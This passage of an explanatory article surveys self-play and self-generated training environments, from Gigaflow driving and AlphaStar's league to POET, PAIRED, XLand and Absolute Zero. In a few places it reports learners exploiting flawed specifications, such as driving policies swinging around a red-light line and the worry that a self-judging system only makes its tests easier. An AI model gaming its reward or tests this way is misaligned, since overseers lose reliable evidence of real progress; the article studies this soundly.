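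Adding 30 minutes of human data made the driving more compatible with other people's. In tests among replays of recorded traffic, the rate of collisions that were the policy's own fault fell from 2.1% of scenarios to 0.7%. A policy trained mainly to imitate people, using 52 days of recordings, had a rate of 1.6%. But the cars trained with the 30 minutes of human data also left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenarios instead of 0.6%, so the share of trips completed without either kind of failure hardly changed (96.8% against 96.7%). With three hours of human data, that share rose to 97.3%.

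Even the version without human demonstrations had some human help. Its maps, starting positions and destinations all came from recordings of real traffic.

### Closer to the road

Other groups have since worked on making the simulation more realistic. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that Gigaflow used only synthetic maps and gave every road user the same basic dynamics. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together but gives each type its own dynamics and rewards, still without human demonstrations. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts an existing policy to a new city through self-play on that city's map, so it needs the map but no local driving records.

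A larger gap lies in what the policy observes. Gigaflow gives its drivers the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles as numbers, whereas a real car has to work them out from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes all earlier self-play results in driving as limited to this simplified input, and extends the method to simulated camera images. This added realism means that each kilometer of practice takes more computing, because the simulator has to produce images instead of lists of positions. It also doesn't cover events that nobody thought to simulate, such as a bird flying straight at the car's camera, an example given by Quanta Magazine.

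Self-play already has some commercial use. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, says it uses self-play to generate realistic simulated traffic, including difficult situations such as 60% of the vehicles attempting a lane change at once. This use is limited to the traffic around a vehicle in simulation and does not involve a self-taught policy driving on public roads.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore too broad. Gigaflow shows that a learner can practise in days if the simulator is good enough, so the pace of real driving need not limit how fast it learns. That pace still limits how quickly anyone can find out whether the simulator was good enough. Gigaflow can simulate 3 million km, roughly its average distance between incidents, in 25 minutes. A hundred test cars each driving 200 km a day would need 150 days to cover that distance, and they would have to cover it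 more than once to measure the incident rate with any precision.

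## What did a zero-sum opponent replace?

The rules of Go determine who wins, but they don't provide an opponent. AlphaGo Zero played against a copy of itself, which kept the difficulty about right and also set the standard, since good play meant play that the copy could not beat.

### An opponent of the right strength

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, used the formula behind Elo ratings to explain why equal strength matters. The formula gives the probability that player $v$ beats player $w$ as

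$$P(v \text{ beats } w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,(f(v) - f(w))}}$$

where $f$ is a player's rating and $\alpha$ sets the scale. The curve is steepest when the players are equal and almost flat when one is far ahead. On the usual scale, a player who gains 10 points raises their win rate against a former equal from 50% to 51.4%. Against someone 800 points weaker, the same improvement raises it from 99.01% to 99.06%. A learner therefore gains almost nothing from playing much weaker opponents, or much stronger ones, and self-play keeps it on the steep part of the curve.

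Go is also a zero-sum game, so one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Suppose the designers had instead given both players a point for every captured stone. Two copies of a program could then have raised both their scores by learning to feed each other stones all game, without either learning to play well. In a zero-sum game the copies cannot raise their scores together, so each has an incentive to punish the other's mistakes. But the learner's average score against its copy also stays level no matter how strong it becomes, so researchers have to measure its progress against other opponents, such as its earlier versions.

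### What the minimax theorem promises

John von Neumann proved the central result about such games in 1928. Let $A$ be a table of the first player's results for every pair of strategies. Each player may choose among strategies at random, the first with probabilities $p$ and the second with probabilities $q$. For any two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies, the minimax theorem states that

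$$\max_p \min_q \; p^{\top} A\, q \;=\; \min_q \max_p \; p^{\top} A\, q$$

On the left, the first player announces a plan and the second picks the best reply. On the right, the roles are reversed. Since the two sides are equal, neither player loses anything by revealing their probabilities. The first player can guarantee a certain average result whatever the second does, and the second can prevent the first from doing any better. In a balanced game this result is a tie, so a player with the right plan will not lose on average to anyone.

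The guarantee also covers human opponents, even if the program has never seen a human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that self-play can in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough computation and memory. It doesn't matter which solution the program finds, because all of one side's optimal plans do equally well against any of the other side's optimal plans.

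But the theorem only establishes that such a plan exists, not that a particular way of training will find it, and solving Go completely would take far more computation than anyone has. The plan is also safe, but it does not necessarily win by as much as possible. In rock-paper-scissors, the safe plan is to play each option a third of the time, which on average only ties with someone who always plays rock.

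### Going in circles

Rock-paper-scissors also shows how self-play can fail. Suppose a program trains only against its latest version, and the first version always plays rock. The second version learns to play paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock. Each new version always beats the one before it, but the fourth is identical to the first.

Balduzzi and colleagues traced this failure to self-play's assumption that a program that beats the latest version will also beat all earlier ones. The assumption holds in a *transitive* game, where the difference between two players' ratings determines the result. They proved that every game in the broad class they studied is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, in which wins against some opponents come with losses against others.

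One remedy is fictitious self-play, where each new version trains against a mixture of all the earlier ones. If the first version plays rock and ties are broken in favour of switching moves, the first six versions play rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors and scissors. The versions keep cycling through the three moves, but after 150 of them the totals are 49 rock, 50 paper and 51 scissors. The mixture is then close to the safe plan of playing each move equally often, although any single version is easy to beat.

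Balduzzi and colleagues compared training methods on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players secretly divide 10 coins among three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. A split of 4–3–3 loses to 5–4–1, which loses to 6–2–2, which loses to 4–3–3. The final program from ordinary self-play did worse than three methods that keep a population of players. But when the researchers kept every version that self-play had produced and judged the whole collection, it slightly outperformed two of the three. On Blotto, at least, much of the trouble came from throwing old versions away. (On a second, related game, the collection still came last.)

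### Why chess and Go mostly escape

AlphaZero trained against the latest version of itself and still became superhuman, so cycles cannot matter equally in every game. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy have few cycles among the weakest strategies, many among those of middling strength and few again near the top.

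"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, each of which beats the next. In the proof, each player begins by placing stones on its own half of the board in an order that encodes an identification number. The 180 points on each half allow enough orders to encode about 1,000 bits. The players then look up their two numbers in a prearranged table, and the player listed as the loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including an enormous cycle. No sensible player would use these strategies, which is consistent with the idea that the longest cycles lie well below expert level.

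Czarnecki and colleagues then sampled about 1,000 players of varying skill in each of several small games and simulated learning. They repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a population with the weakest player that could beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling, while those above a critical size almost always reached the best player. The version of Go they tested used a 3 × 3 board, so applying the result to the full game is an extrapolation. *JiangJun* (2023) provides some evidence from a full-size game. It analyzed over 10,000 records of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found the most cycling at middle ratings.

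On this account, a program that starts at a higher level of skill needs fewer kinds of opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues list tree search and imitation of human players among the ways to get such a start, so AlphaGo Zero's search may have protected it from cycles as well as improving its moves. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tried more elaborate ways of choosing AlphaZero's opponents in chess. They gained little over plain self-play and suggested that chess may be transitive.

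### AlphaStar's league

Cycles are harder to avoid in StarCraft II, a video game of resource gathering and warfare, because each type of unit is strong against some types and weak against others, and a player cannot see everything the opponent is building. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) found a strong correlation between strength and the number of cyclic relations among DeepMind's StarCraft players, unlike in simpler games such as Hex.

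DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, reached the game's Grandmaster league in 2019, rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe training it in a league of 12 learning programs, which regularly added frozen copies of themselves to it. By the end of the 44-day run, the league contained almost 900 programs.

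Three of the programs were *main agents*, which were trained to beat every opponent. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past members of the league. Most of the remaining 15% were against past players they could no longer beat. The other nine programs were *exploiters*. Some were trained to find flaws in the current main agents, and the others to find weaknesses shared by the whole league. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compared an exploiter to a friend who helps a player train by exposing the player's flaws, without trying to become a good all-round player themselves.

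The league software chose past opponents using the learner's chance $x$ of beating each one. By default, it weighted each opponent by $(1-x)^k$, where $k$ is a positive constant, so the hardest opponents came up most often. For struggling main agents, it used $x(1-x)$, which is largest for an even match. For example, if a learner beats three past players in 99%, 50% and 5% of games, the default rule with $k = 1$ gives them about 1%, 34% and 65% of its games. The second rule gives them 3%, 81% and 15%. Because $x(1-x)$ is also proportional to the slope of the Elo curve, the second rule favors opponents against whom a small improvement is easiest to detect.

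Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of these choices in a smaller setup, with one map, one of the game's three races and limited training. Pure self-play reached an Elo rating of 1,519, against 1,143 for fictitious self-play, which wastes many games on opponents the learner already beats. But pure self-play forgot more of how to beat earlier versions, and its win rate against its most difficult past version averaged 46%, compared with 69% for fictitious self-play. A half-and-half mix of self-play and weighted past opponents reached 1,540 and 71%, and adding both kinds of exploiter raised the rating to 1,824.

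They also varied how much the program learned from human players, using recordings of 971,000 games:

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation first, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitator | 1,400 |
| The same, with a reward for following strategies sampled from human games | 1,540 |

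The version without human data was worse than the game's "very easy" built-in bot, which was rated 418. An evenly matched opponent does not help here, because neither side has discovered the good strategies. A program that fights competently with ground units will at first do worse if it builds aircraft, and it would have to get thousands of steps right before the aircraft became useful. DeepMind judged that even with the full league there would be "almost no chance" of success without prior knowledge. The test supports a weaker claim, because the training was short. Human games were useful throughout training, since a version that used them only as a starting point was rated just 84 points above imitation alone.

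### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

The number of possible actions was probably not the only problem in StarCraft. In the board game Diplomacy, players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe, write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible combinations of orders in a turn. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) nevertheless trained a program called DORA without human games. They used the "no-press" form of the game, in which players may not talk.

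Unlike AlphaStar, DORA had a simulator it could use to look ahead. Before each turn, its network proposes a manageable set of orders for each player. The program then simulates the results one turn ahead and calculates an approximate equilibrium, a set of plans in which no player would gain by changing only their own. To find good orders that the network did not propose, it changes good ones in one small area of the map. In a popular two-player version of the game, France against Austria, DORA averaged a score of 78%, corrected for luck, over 26 games against top human players.

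Bakhtin and colleagues then used the same method for the full game with seven players. This game is still zero-sum overall because the players divide a fixed score, but two players can now both gain at the expense of a third, and the minimax guarantee no longer applies. The researchers placed one copy of a program among six copies of another, so a score of 14.3% (one seventh) would mean equal performance. SearchBot is an earlier program based on human games. The "human-started" program used DORA's general method but began with networks trained on human games.

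| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started program | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started program | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started program | 2.2% |

DORA dominated when most of the players were copies of it but did poorly as the only copy, even among programs from a second run of its own training. This is probably because attacks in Diplomacy often need one unit to support another, and a supporting order works only if it matches the attacker's move exactly. Each group of players can settle on its own conventions about who attacks and who supports. A player with different conventions fails to match them, even if it would play well with copies of itself.

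When Bakhtin and colleagues entered DORA in a 200-game tournament the following year, with one program and six people in each game, it ranked 32nd of the 43 participants with at least five games. Its average score was 13%, so ignorance of human habits made it mediocre and not helpless. First place went to a new program, Diplodocus, which also learned through self-play but with a modified goal:

$$\tilde{u}(\pi) = u(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

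Here $u(\pi)$ is the score that policy $\pi$ expects to get, and $\tau$ is a policy trained to imitate human players. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ departs from $\tau$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for departing. Diplodocus models the other players with a range of values of $\lambda$, some of them large, so it predicts that they will play roughly as humans do. For its own moves it mostly uses a very small $\lambda$, which lets it look for the best response. Its average score was 27%, against 25% for the best-ranked human. The margins of error were too wide to show that it was better than the top players, but three experts who judged the games without knowing which program was which all picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest.

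This problem arises when players have to cooperate, so adding players does not always cause it. Self-play has also produced strong programs for six-player poker, which Bakhtin and colleagues attribute to the game being highly adversarial.

### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own. They share a single score, which depends on giving good hints from a limited supply. Two copies of a program might settle on the convention that a hint about color means "play your newest card." A new partner who takes the same hint to mean "keep this card" will ruin the game, though either convention works if both players share it.

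Bakhtin and colleagues cite two 2021 papers on Hanabi as evidence that simple self-play produces poor partners for humans or humanlike programs. They argue that unlimited computation would not help, because there may be arbitrarily many workable conventions and people use only a few. They say, for example, that a program that learned to communicate only by talking to itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English. Other researchers have tried to build good partners without human data, with some success in simplified settings.

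Self-play can therefore discover what works against any opponent, but learning which of several equally good conventions people follow requires human data, even when the rules, simulator and score are perfect.

### Superhuman programs that still lose

Programs can have serious weaknesses even in games where the minimax theorem applies. After DORA had beaten top humans at two-player Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues froze it and trained an exploiter solely to beat it. The exploiter started from DORA's own networks and won 90.5% of the time. Its task was easier than DORA's because it faced only one known opponent, while DORA had to balance its choices against every possible reply. DORA had also only approximated the unbeatable strategy.

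In Diplomacy, some of this weakness may come from the secret, simultaneous orders, which make any predictable habit exploitable. Go has no secret moves, but Zahavy and colleagues cite two 2022 papers (Timbers et al. and Wang et al.) in which superhuman Go programs were vulnerable to adversarial attacks. They argue that a program with limited memory, computation and experience settles on one imperfect way of playing, which may fail in situations it did not encounter in training. Two copies of the program are unlikely to produce those situations, because neither has learned to aim for them. An even score in self-play is therefore weak evidence that a program has no large flaws.

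Attempts to repair such flaws have had mixed results. When Bakhtin and colleagues let DORA search for additional orders during play, the exploiter's win rate fell only to 85.8%. Training AlphaStar's main agents against exploiters made them more robust, but Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that their online matches did not directly measure whether people could learn to exploit the program by playing it repeatedly. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player quoted by DeepMind, said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

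Zahavy and colleagues instead trained a varied team of chess players within a single AlphaZero network, rewarding most of them for placing their pieces differently from their teammates. The team solved more positions than ordinary AlphaZero on all five sets of difficult chess puzzles, many of them solvable by people but hard for computers. The gain was smaller in full games, where the best single player was 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero and a method for choosing among the players' moves raised the advantage to 50.

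## Can a learner generate the environments it trains in?

Most tasks, such as a robot stacking blocks, have no opponent, so a copy of the learner's policy cannot keep the difficulty right by playing the other side. Something else has to choose tasks that the learner cannot do yet but could learn.

The simplest method is to choose environments at random, which researchers call domain randomization. Another is to train a second program to make the learner fail. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) uses mazes to illustrate the problems with both. Blocks dropped at random on a grid rarely form walls, so most random mazes are easy. A program trained only to make the learner fail can wall off the goal, and the learner gains nothing from a maze with no solution.

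### Setting a task by doing it

One way to guarantee that a task is possible is to have another agent do it first. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) trained two policies, Alice and Bob, that take turns controlling the same body. Alice acts for a while, then stops. If the environment can be reset, the program resets it and Bob has to reach the state in which Alice stopped. If actions are reversible, Bob can instead start where Alice stopped and undo what Alice did.

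The rewards depend on how long each of them takes:

$$R_B = -\gamma\, t_B, \qquad R_A = \gamma \max(0,\; t_B - t_A)$$

Here $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the numbers of steps Alice and Bob take, and $\gamma$ is a scaling factor. If Bob fails, $t_B$ is set to the number of steps that were left after Alice's turn. Suppose an episode lasts at most 80 steps and $\gamma$ is 1. If Alice spends 10 steps on a task and Bob repeats it in 10, Alice gets nothing. If Bob needs 30, Alice gets 20, and if Bob fails, Alice gets $70 - 10 = 60$. But if Alice spends 30 steps and Bob fails, Alice gets only $50 - 30 = 20$. Alice therefore does best by finding the quickest task that Bob cannot yet do, which is usually just beyond Bob's current ability.

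In one experiment, the agent had to turn on a light, flip a switch to open a door and reach a flag on the other side of a wall. Alice at first touched nothing, then set tasks involving one object, and later two and three. When the researchers made Alice act at random, it never used more than one object. Bob learned to reach the flag in far fewer attempts after training with Alice, though the researchers did not include the games with Alice in that count.

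The benefit also depended on how closely Alice's tasks resembled the real task, which always began in the dark. When Alice started in the dark in only 30% of games, Bob got good practice from undoing her actions, because he often had to turn the light back on, but poor practice from repeating them, because the light was usually already on when he began.

In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI used the same idea to train a simulated robot arm, this time with Alice as the only source of goals. Alice rearranged objects on a table, and Bob had to produce the same arrangement from the same starting point. Alice earned 5 points whenever Bob failed. Bob then learned partly by imitating Alice's actions, which showed how to reach the goal. The resulting policy could stack blocks, set a table and solve simple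 puzzles, although the researchers had not trained it on those tasks. They tested it only in simulation.

Dennis and colleagues object that asymmetric self-play finds new tasks in an existing environment but does not create new environments. Alice, the agent that sets the tasks, can rearrange the objects on the table but cannot add new ones or change the table itself.

### Evolving obstacle courses

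*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) also uses a program to create the environments. The learner is a simulated two-legged walker in a two-dimensional landscape. POET starts with flat ground and one untrained walker, then builds up a collection of obstacle courses, each paired with its own walker.

Once a walker can finish its course, POET may copy the course with random changes to its gaps, stumps, stairs or roughness. It tests walkers on the new course and keeps the course only if the score is between 50 and 300, which rules out courses that are too hard or too easy. A course counts as solved when a walker reaches the end and scores at least 230. POET favours new courses that are unlike those it already has. Each walker keeps practising on its own course, and at intervals POET tests every walker on the other courses and replaces a course's current walker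 if another does better there.

When Wang and colleagues turned off these swaps, POET solved none of the courses in their hardest category. In one run with swaps, the walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET moved a copy of it to a course with small stumps, where it kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where further practice raised its score to 349, compared with 309 for the original walker after the same amount of computation.

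Training walkers directly on three courses that POET had created and solved, with five attempts at each, gave best scores of 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to stop in front of a difficult obstacle, since they lost 100 points for falling and almost none for standing still. Training on a series of increasingly hard courses leading up to the target, with the same amount of computation as POET, often worked in the easiest of three difficulty categories but not in the other two.

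This comparison favors POET, because the test could include only courses that POET had solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some after-the-fact analysis is hard to avoid when a system has no target set in advance. The experiment without swaps is better evidence, because it compares two versions of the same system.

### Regret

POET's limits of 50 and 300 points suit one walking simulator, and someone had to choose them. Dennis and colleagues looked for a measure that would work without such tuning. Their method, PAIRED, trains three programs. One builds mazes, and two others, the protagonist and the antagonist, try to solve them. The protagonist is the one the researchers want to train. The builder's reward is the protagonist's *regret*:

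$$\text{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi^P, \pi^A) = U^{\theta}(\pi^A) - U^{\theta}(\pi^P)$$

Here $\theta$ describes the maze, and $U^{\theta}(\pi^A)$ and $U^{\theta}(\pi^P)$ are the antagonist's and protagonist's scores in it. True regret compares the protagonist with the best possible player. That player isn't available, so the method uses the antagonist instead.

| Maze | Antagonist's score | Protagonist's score | Regret |
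|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable, and the protagonist does it badly | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| No route to the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Solvable, but too hard for both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The builder earns no reward for a maze that is impossible or trivial. If faster solutions score higher, the builder also earns more for easier mazes among those the protagonist fails. When the protagonist fails both, a short maze that the antagonist solves for 0.9 gives more regret than a long one it solves for 0.6. As the protagonist learns to solve the easy mazes, the builder has to find harder ones to keep earning reward.

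The last row of the table shows a weakness of PAIRED. The builder cannot distinguish a maze that is too hard for both players from one with no solution, so PAIRED can advance only as fast as its antagonist learns.

The builder and the antagonist together play a zero-sum game against the protagonist, so the minimax theorem applies again. If training reaches an equilibrium in which the builder and antagonist jointly do as well as they can, the protagonist minimizes its worst-case regret. Dennis and colleagues note that training several agents together may never reach such an equilibrium.

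The protagonists were tested on human-designed mazes, with 50 attempts at each. Those trained with PAIRED solved one called Labyrinth 40% of the time and another called Maze 18% of the time. Protagonists trained against a builder rewarded only for their failure solved them 10% and 0% of the time, and those trained on random mazes solved neither. PAIRED was clearly the best of the three methods, but its protagonists still failed most attempts at both mazes.

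### When careful choice is no better than chance

Training an antagonist takes a lot of compute, and several later methods instead estimate regret from the learner's own past performance. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested the leading methods in a simulator where robots must cross a cluttered area without hitting obstacles. With several robots at once, none did better than choosing levels at random.

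One common estimate of regret takes the learner's best result so far on a level and subtracts the result it now predicts. Suppose a robot always succeeds on a level, for a score of 1, but can see so little of its surroundings that it predicts only 0.6. Its true regret is 0, but the estimate is 0.4, so the robot keeps training on a level it has already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues checked this estimate on 2,500 levels and found no correlation with how much the robot could still learn. The estimate was slightly higher on levels where the robot succeeded more often. They suspect poor predictions of this kind are the cause.

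Their alternative is to measure how often the learner succeeds. If it solves a level with probability $p$, they define the level's learnability as $p(1-p)$, the formula that AlphaStar's league used to choose past opponents for struggling main agents. A level the learner solves in half its attempts scores 0.25, and one it always or never solves scores 0. By default, their method tests the current policy on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores, and trains on an equal mixture of these and new random levels. It outperformed random choice and the existing methods in all four of their test settings.

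The results are therefore stronger evidence against poor estimates of regret than against choosing tasks carefully. Regret worked well in settings simple enough for Rutherford and colleagues to calculate it. But their method tries 5,000 levels to find 1,000 good ones, which takes little time in a fast simulator and would be far less attractive if each attempt took an hour. It also needs a random generator that sometimes produces useful levels, and Dennis and colleagues found such levels lacking in random mazes.

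Learnability can also be misleading when luck decides the outcome. The investment firm Amplify Partners reports an example from Noam Brown, in which a teacher is rewarded when its student succeeds half the time and asks the student to guess a coin toss. The student will always be right about half the time, so the task keeps the maximum learnability score of 0.25 and never teaches anything. PAIRED can also be misled because, to reduce noise, it compares the antagonist's best result over several attempts with the protagonist's average. Two equally good players guessing coin tosses would therefore appear to have a regret of nearly 0.5.

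### XLand and AdA

A maze builder can produce endless mazes, but the learner's goal is the same in each. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) varied the goals too in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. Their environment, XLand, is a three-dimensional world of floors, ramps and movable objects, in which up to three players each see the scene from their own position.

A goal combines simple conditions, such as being near an object, holding it or seeing another player. One goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the opponent, and the other's is not to be seen. There are about 200 basic conditions, and a goal can have up to three alternatives of three conditions each, which allows more than $10^{37}$ different two-player games. A world of 9 by 9 tiles can have more than $10^{16}$ layouts. These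 counts overstate the variety, because all the games use the same few relationships between the same kinds of object.

Stooke and colleagues trained groups of agents over several generations, each learning from the one before. The software kept adjusting the mix of tasks based on the agents' performance. Reinforcement learning on a fixed mix did not produce an agent capable across the whole range of tasks. The final agent earned at least some reward on every test task that a person could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag it had not practised.

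Scoring some reward is a weak test, because a player gets a point for every step on which its goal holds and could pass by meeting the goal for just one of a game's 900 steps. Further training gave more encouraging results. About 30 minutes of practice on a new task could greatly improve the agent's score, while an agent trained from scratch on the same task often failed completely.

DeepMind's next agent, AdA, learned to improve during the test itself. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares it with human players on 30 new tasks that people had written for a later version of XLand. Over repeated attempts at a task, the median score rose for both AdA and the people, and AdA's rose at least as steeply on most tasks, especially over the first few attempts. AdA improved with practice on more than 80% of the tasks. This ability is more useful than doing well at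 the first attempt, because the agent can work out something its training did not cover. The new tasks still took place in the kind of world it had trained in.

### Environments written as code or generated as video

POET could change only a few features of its landscape, whereas a computer program can describe almost any course or game that a physics simulator can run. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore has a language model write each new environment as code, along with a test of whether the learner has succeeded. A language model also judges whether the task is interestingly different from earlier ones. *EnvScaler* does something similar for agents that use software tools.

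Having a language model write environments as programs greatly widens the range of possible environments but creates new ways to fail. A generated program may run without posing the task in its description, or its success test may accept the wrong outcome. The driving policies in Tartu learned to swing around a line that represented a red light, even though people had written that rule carefully. A language model that writes thousands of rules will make some similar mistakes, and a learner will tend to find them.

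Genie 3, which DeepMind announced in 2025, generates a world from a text description without a hand-written physics simulator. The world is a stream of images that responds to a player's actions. DeepMind has placed SIMA 2, a game-playing agent built on its Gemini language model, in some of these worlds. Gemini proposes tasks for the agent and estimates how well it did.

MuZero also searched with a learned model, but it trained on real games, which eventually exposed the model's errors. An agent that practises only in generated worlds lacks that check. If the generated images show a box passing through a wall, the agent may learn to push boxes through walls, and a language model that scores it from the same images may mark this as a success.

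The systems differ in how much people designed:

| System | Range of possible environments | Physics | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric self-play | One world and its objects, chosen by people | Existing simulator | People define when Bob has matched the target |
| POET | Five obstacle settings chosen by people | Existing simulator | People reward forward movement and penalize falls |
| PAIRED | Positions of the start, goal and blocks on a grid | Grid rules written by people | People reward reaching the goal |
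| XLand and AdA | Combinations of parts and conditions chosen by people | Game engine | The program checks conditions that people defined |
| OMNI-EPIC | Whatever the language model can program | Existing simulator | The language model writes the test |
| Genie 3 with SIMA 2 | Whatever the network can generate from a description | Learned from data | A language model estimates success |

The last two systems required less design by hand, but both depend heavily on models trained on human material. OMNI-EPIC, for example, uses a language model trained on human writing to judge which tasks are interesting.

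### The case for open-endedness

Some researchers think such systems are the most promising route to general intelligence. Clune (2019), a co-author of the POET paper, argued in *AI-GAs* that AI should learn to generate its own training environments, network designs and learning algorithms. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) went further in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer finds both new and possible to learn from. Random noise is always new, but it doesn't qualify because an observer can't learn from it.

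Wang and colleagues give the main reasons for generating environments in the POET paper. Nobody knows which skills today's systems would have to learn on the way to general intelligence, so a curriculum that people plan in advance will probably leave out important steps. Practising a fixed task such as Go will not teach a program to write poetry, however long the practice continues. Evolution, the only process known to have produced human intelligence, created new problems along with the creatures that solved them, such as tall trees and the giraffes that could reach their leaves.

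The experiments partly support the first reason. The crouching walker learned to walk better on flat ground only after training on a course with stumps, which few people would have planned. In XLand, a changing mix of tasks also worked where a fixed one did not. These results concern the order of tasks within a range that people had already set, and they are much weaker evidence about whether a system could extend that range by itself.

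The second reason also applies to the systems built so far. Wang and colleagues write that a process is truly open-ended only if the environment changes, ultimately including the reward function. POET's reward never changed, and its walkers learned only to walk. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 recent papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) find that nearly all study systems that improve against a fixed, external standard. OMNI-EPIC can write new success tests, but a system that sets its own standards needs some other way to tell whether it is getting better or only making its tests easier.

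Evolution did not have this difficulty, because survival determined which creatures did well and the physical world has no simulation errors. It also took more than a billion years. Evolution is therefore a good reason to think that an open-ended process can produce general intelligence, but not that one would do so with a practical amount of computing, or in a simulator with errors to exploit.

Progress in such a process is also hard to measure. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up to the original system, lists the lack of a general measure of open-ended progress among the obstacles to judging POET's potential. A program can make its landscapes more and more complicated without teaching the walker anything useful elsewhere. The agents in the PAIRED, XLand, AdA and robot arm projects were all tested for general skills on tasks that people had designed.

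## Can a language model set its own problems and learn from them?

OMNI-EPIC uses a language model to write environments for a separate learner. A language model can also write problems for itself, since it can produce both questions and answers as text. Researchers call the model the *proposer* when it writes a task and the *solver* when it attempts one. The model may write questions it can't answer correctly, so the system also needs a *verifier*, a procedure that checks whether an answer is right.

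Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models on math and coding problems with checkable answers, but people usually collect the problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model without these collections. They worried that people could not keep writing enough good problems, and that a system that had surpassed people might learn little from human-written ones.

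### Three problems from one program

Absolute Zero uses one language model as both proposer and solver, and all its problems concern short Python programs. For example, a program might add up the even numbers in a list, so the input 3, 4, 10 gives the output 14. Hiding the output, the input or the program gives three different problems.

In a *deduction* problem, the solver sees the program and the input and has to predict the output. In an *abduction* problem, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input that produces that output. In an *induction* problem, it sees a short description and several inputs with their outputs, and has to write the program.

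For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and a *code executor* runs the program in Python to produce the output. The model can therefore set a problem it cannot solve and still get a correct answer key. For induction, the proposer takes a program from an earlier problem and writes new inputs and a description, and the executor produces the outputs.

The executor also rejects bad problems. A program has to run without errors and return something, and it may not use certain packages that could damage the computer. It also has to give the same output twice in a row, which is meant to exclude programs that depend on chance, like the coin toss in Noam Brown's example. A program that tosses one fair coin would still pass half the time.

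Checking the solver's answer is just as mechanical. For deduction, the executor compares the predicted output with the real one. For abduction, it runs the program on the solver's input and checks that the result matches the required output, so a list containing only 14 is as good an answer as 3, 4, 10. For induction, the solver gets only half of the examples, and its program has to be right on the other half too. Otherwise it could pass with a program that just lists the examples it was given.

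The researchers gave the model one example to start from, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say it could have started without it. Before any training, the model writes an initial set of problems. After that, whenever it proposes a deduction or abduction problem, its prompt includes a few earlier ones and an instruction to write something different.

### What makes a good question

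The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. If $\bar{r}$ is the share of attempts that solve a problem, then

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the solver tries each problem eight times. If it solves a problem once, $\bar{r} = 0.125$ and the proposer gets a reward of 0.875. If it solves the problem four times, the reward is 0.5, and if it solves the problem every time or not at all, the reward is zero. The formula therefore gives the highest reward for problems that are barely solvable, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a reward for moderate difficulty.

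The small number of attempts softens this preference, because very hard problems often go unsolved in all eight attempts and earn nothing. If the solver's true chance of success is $p$, the proposer's average reward is $(1-p) - (1-p)^8$, which is highest when $p$ is about 0.26.

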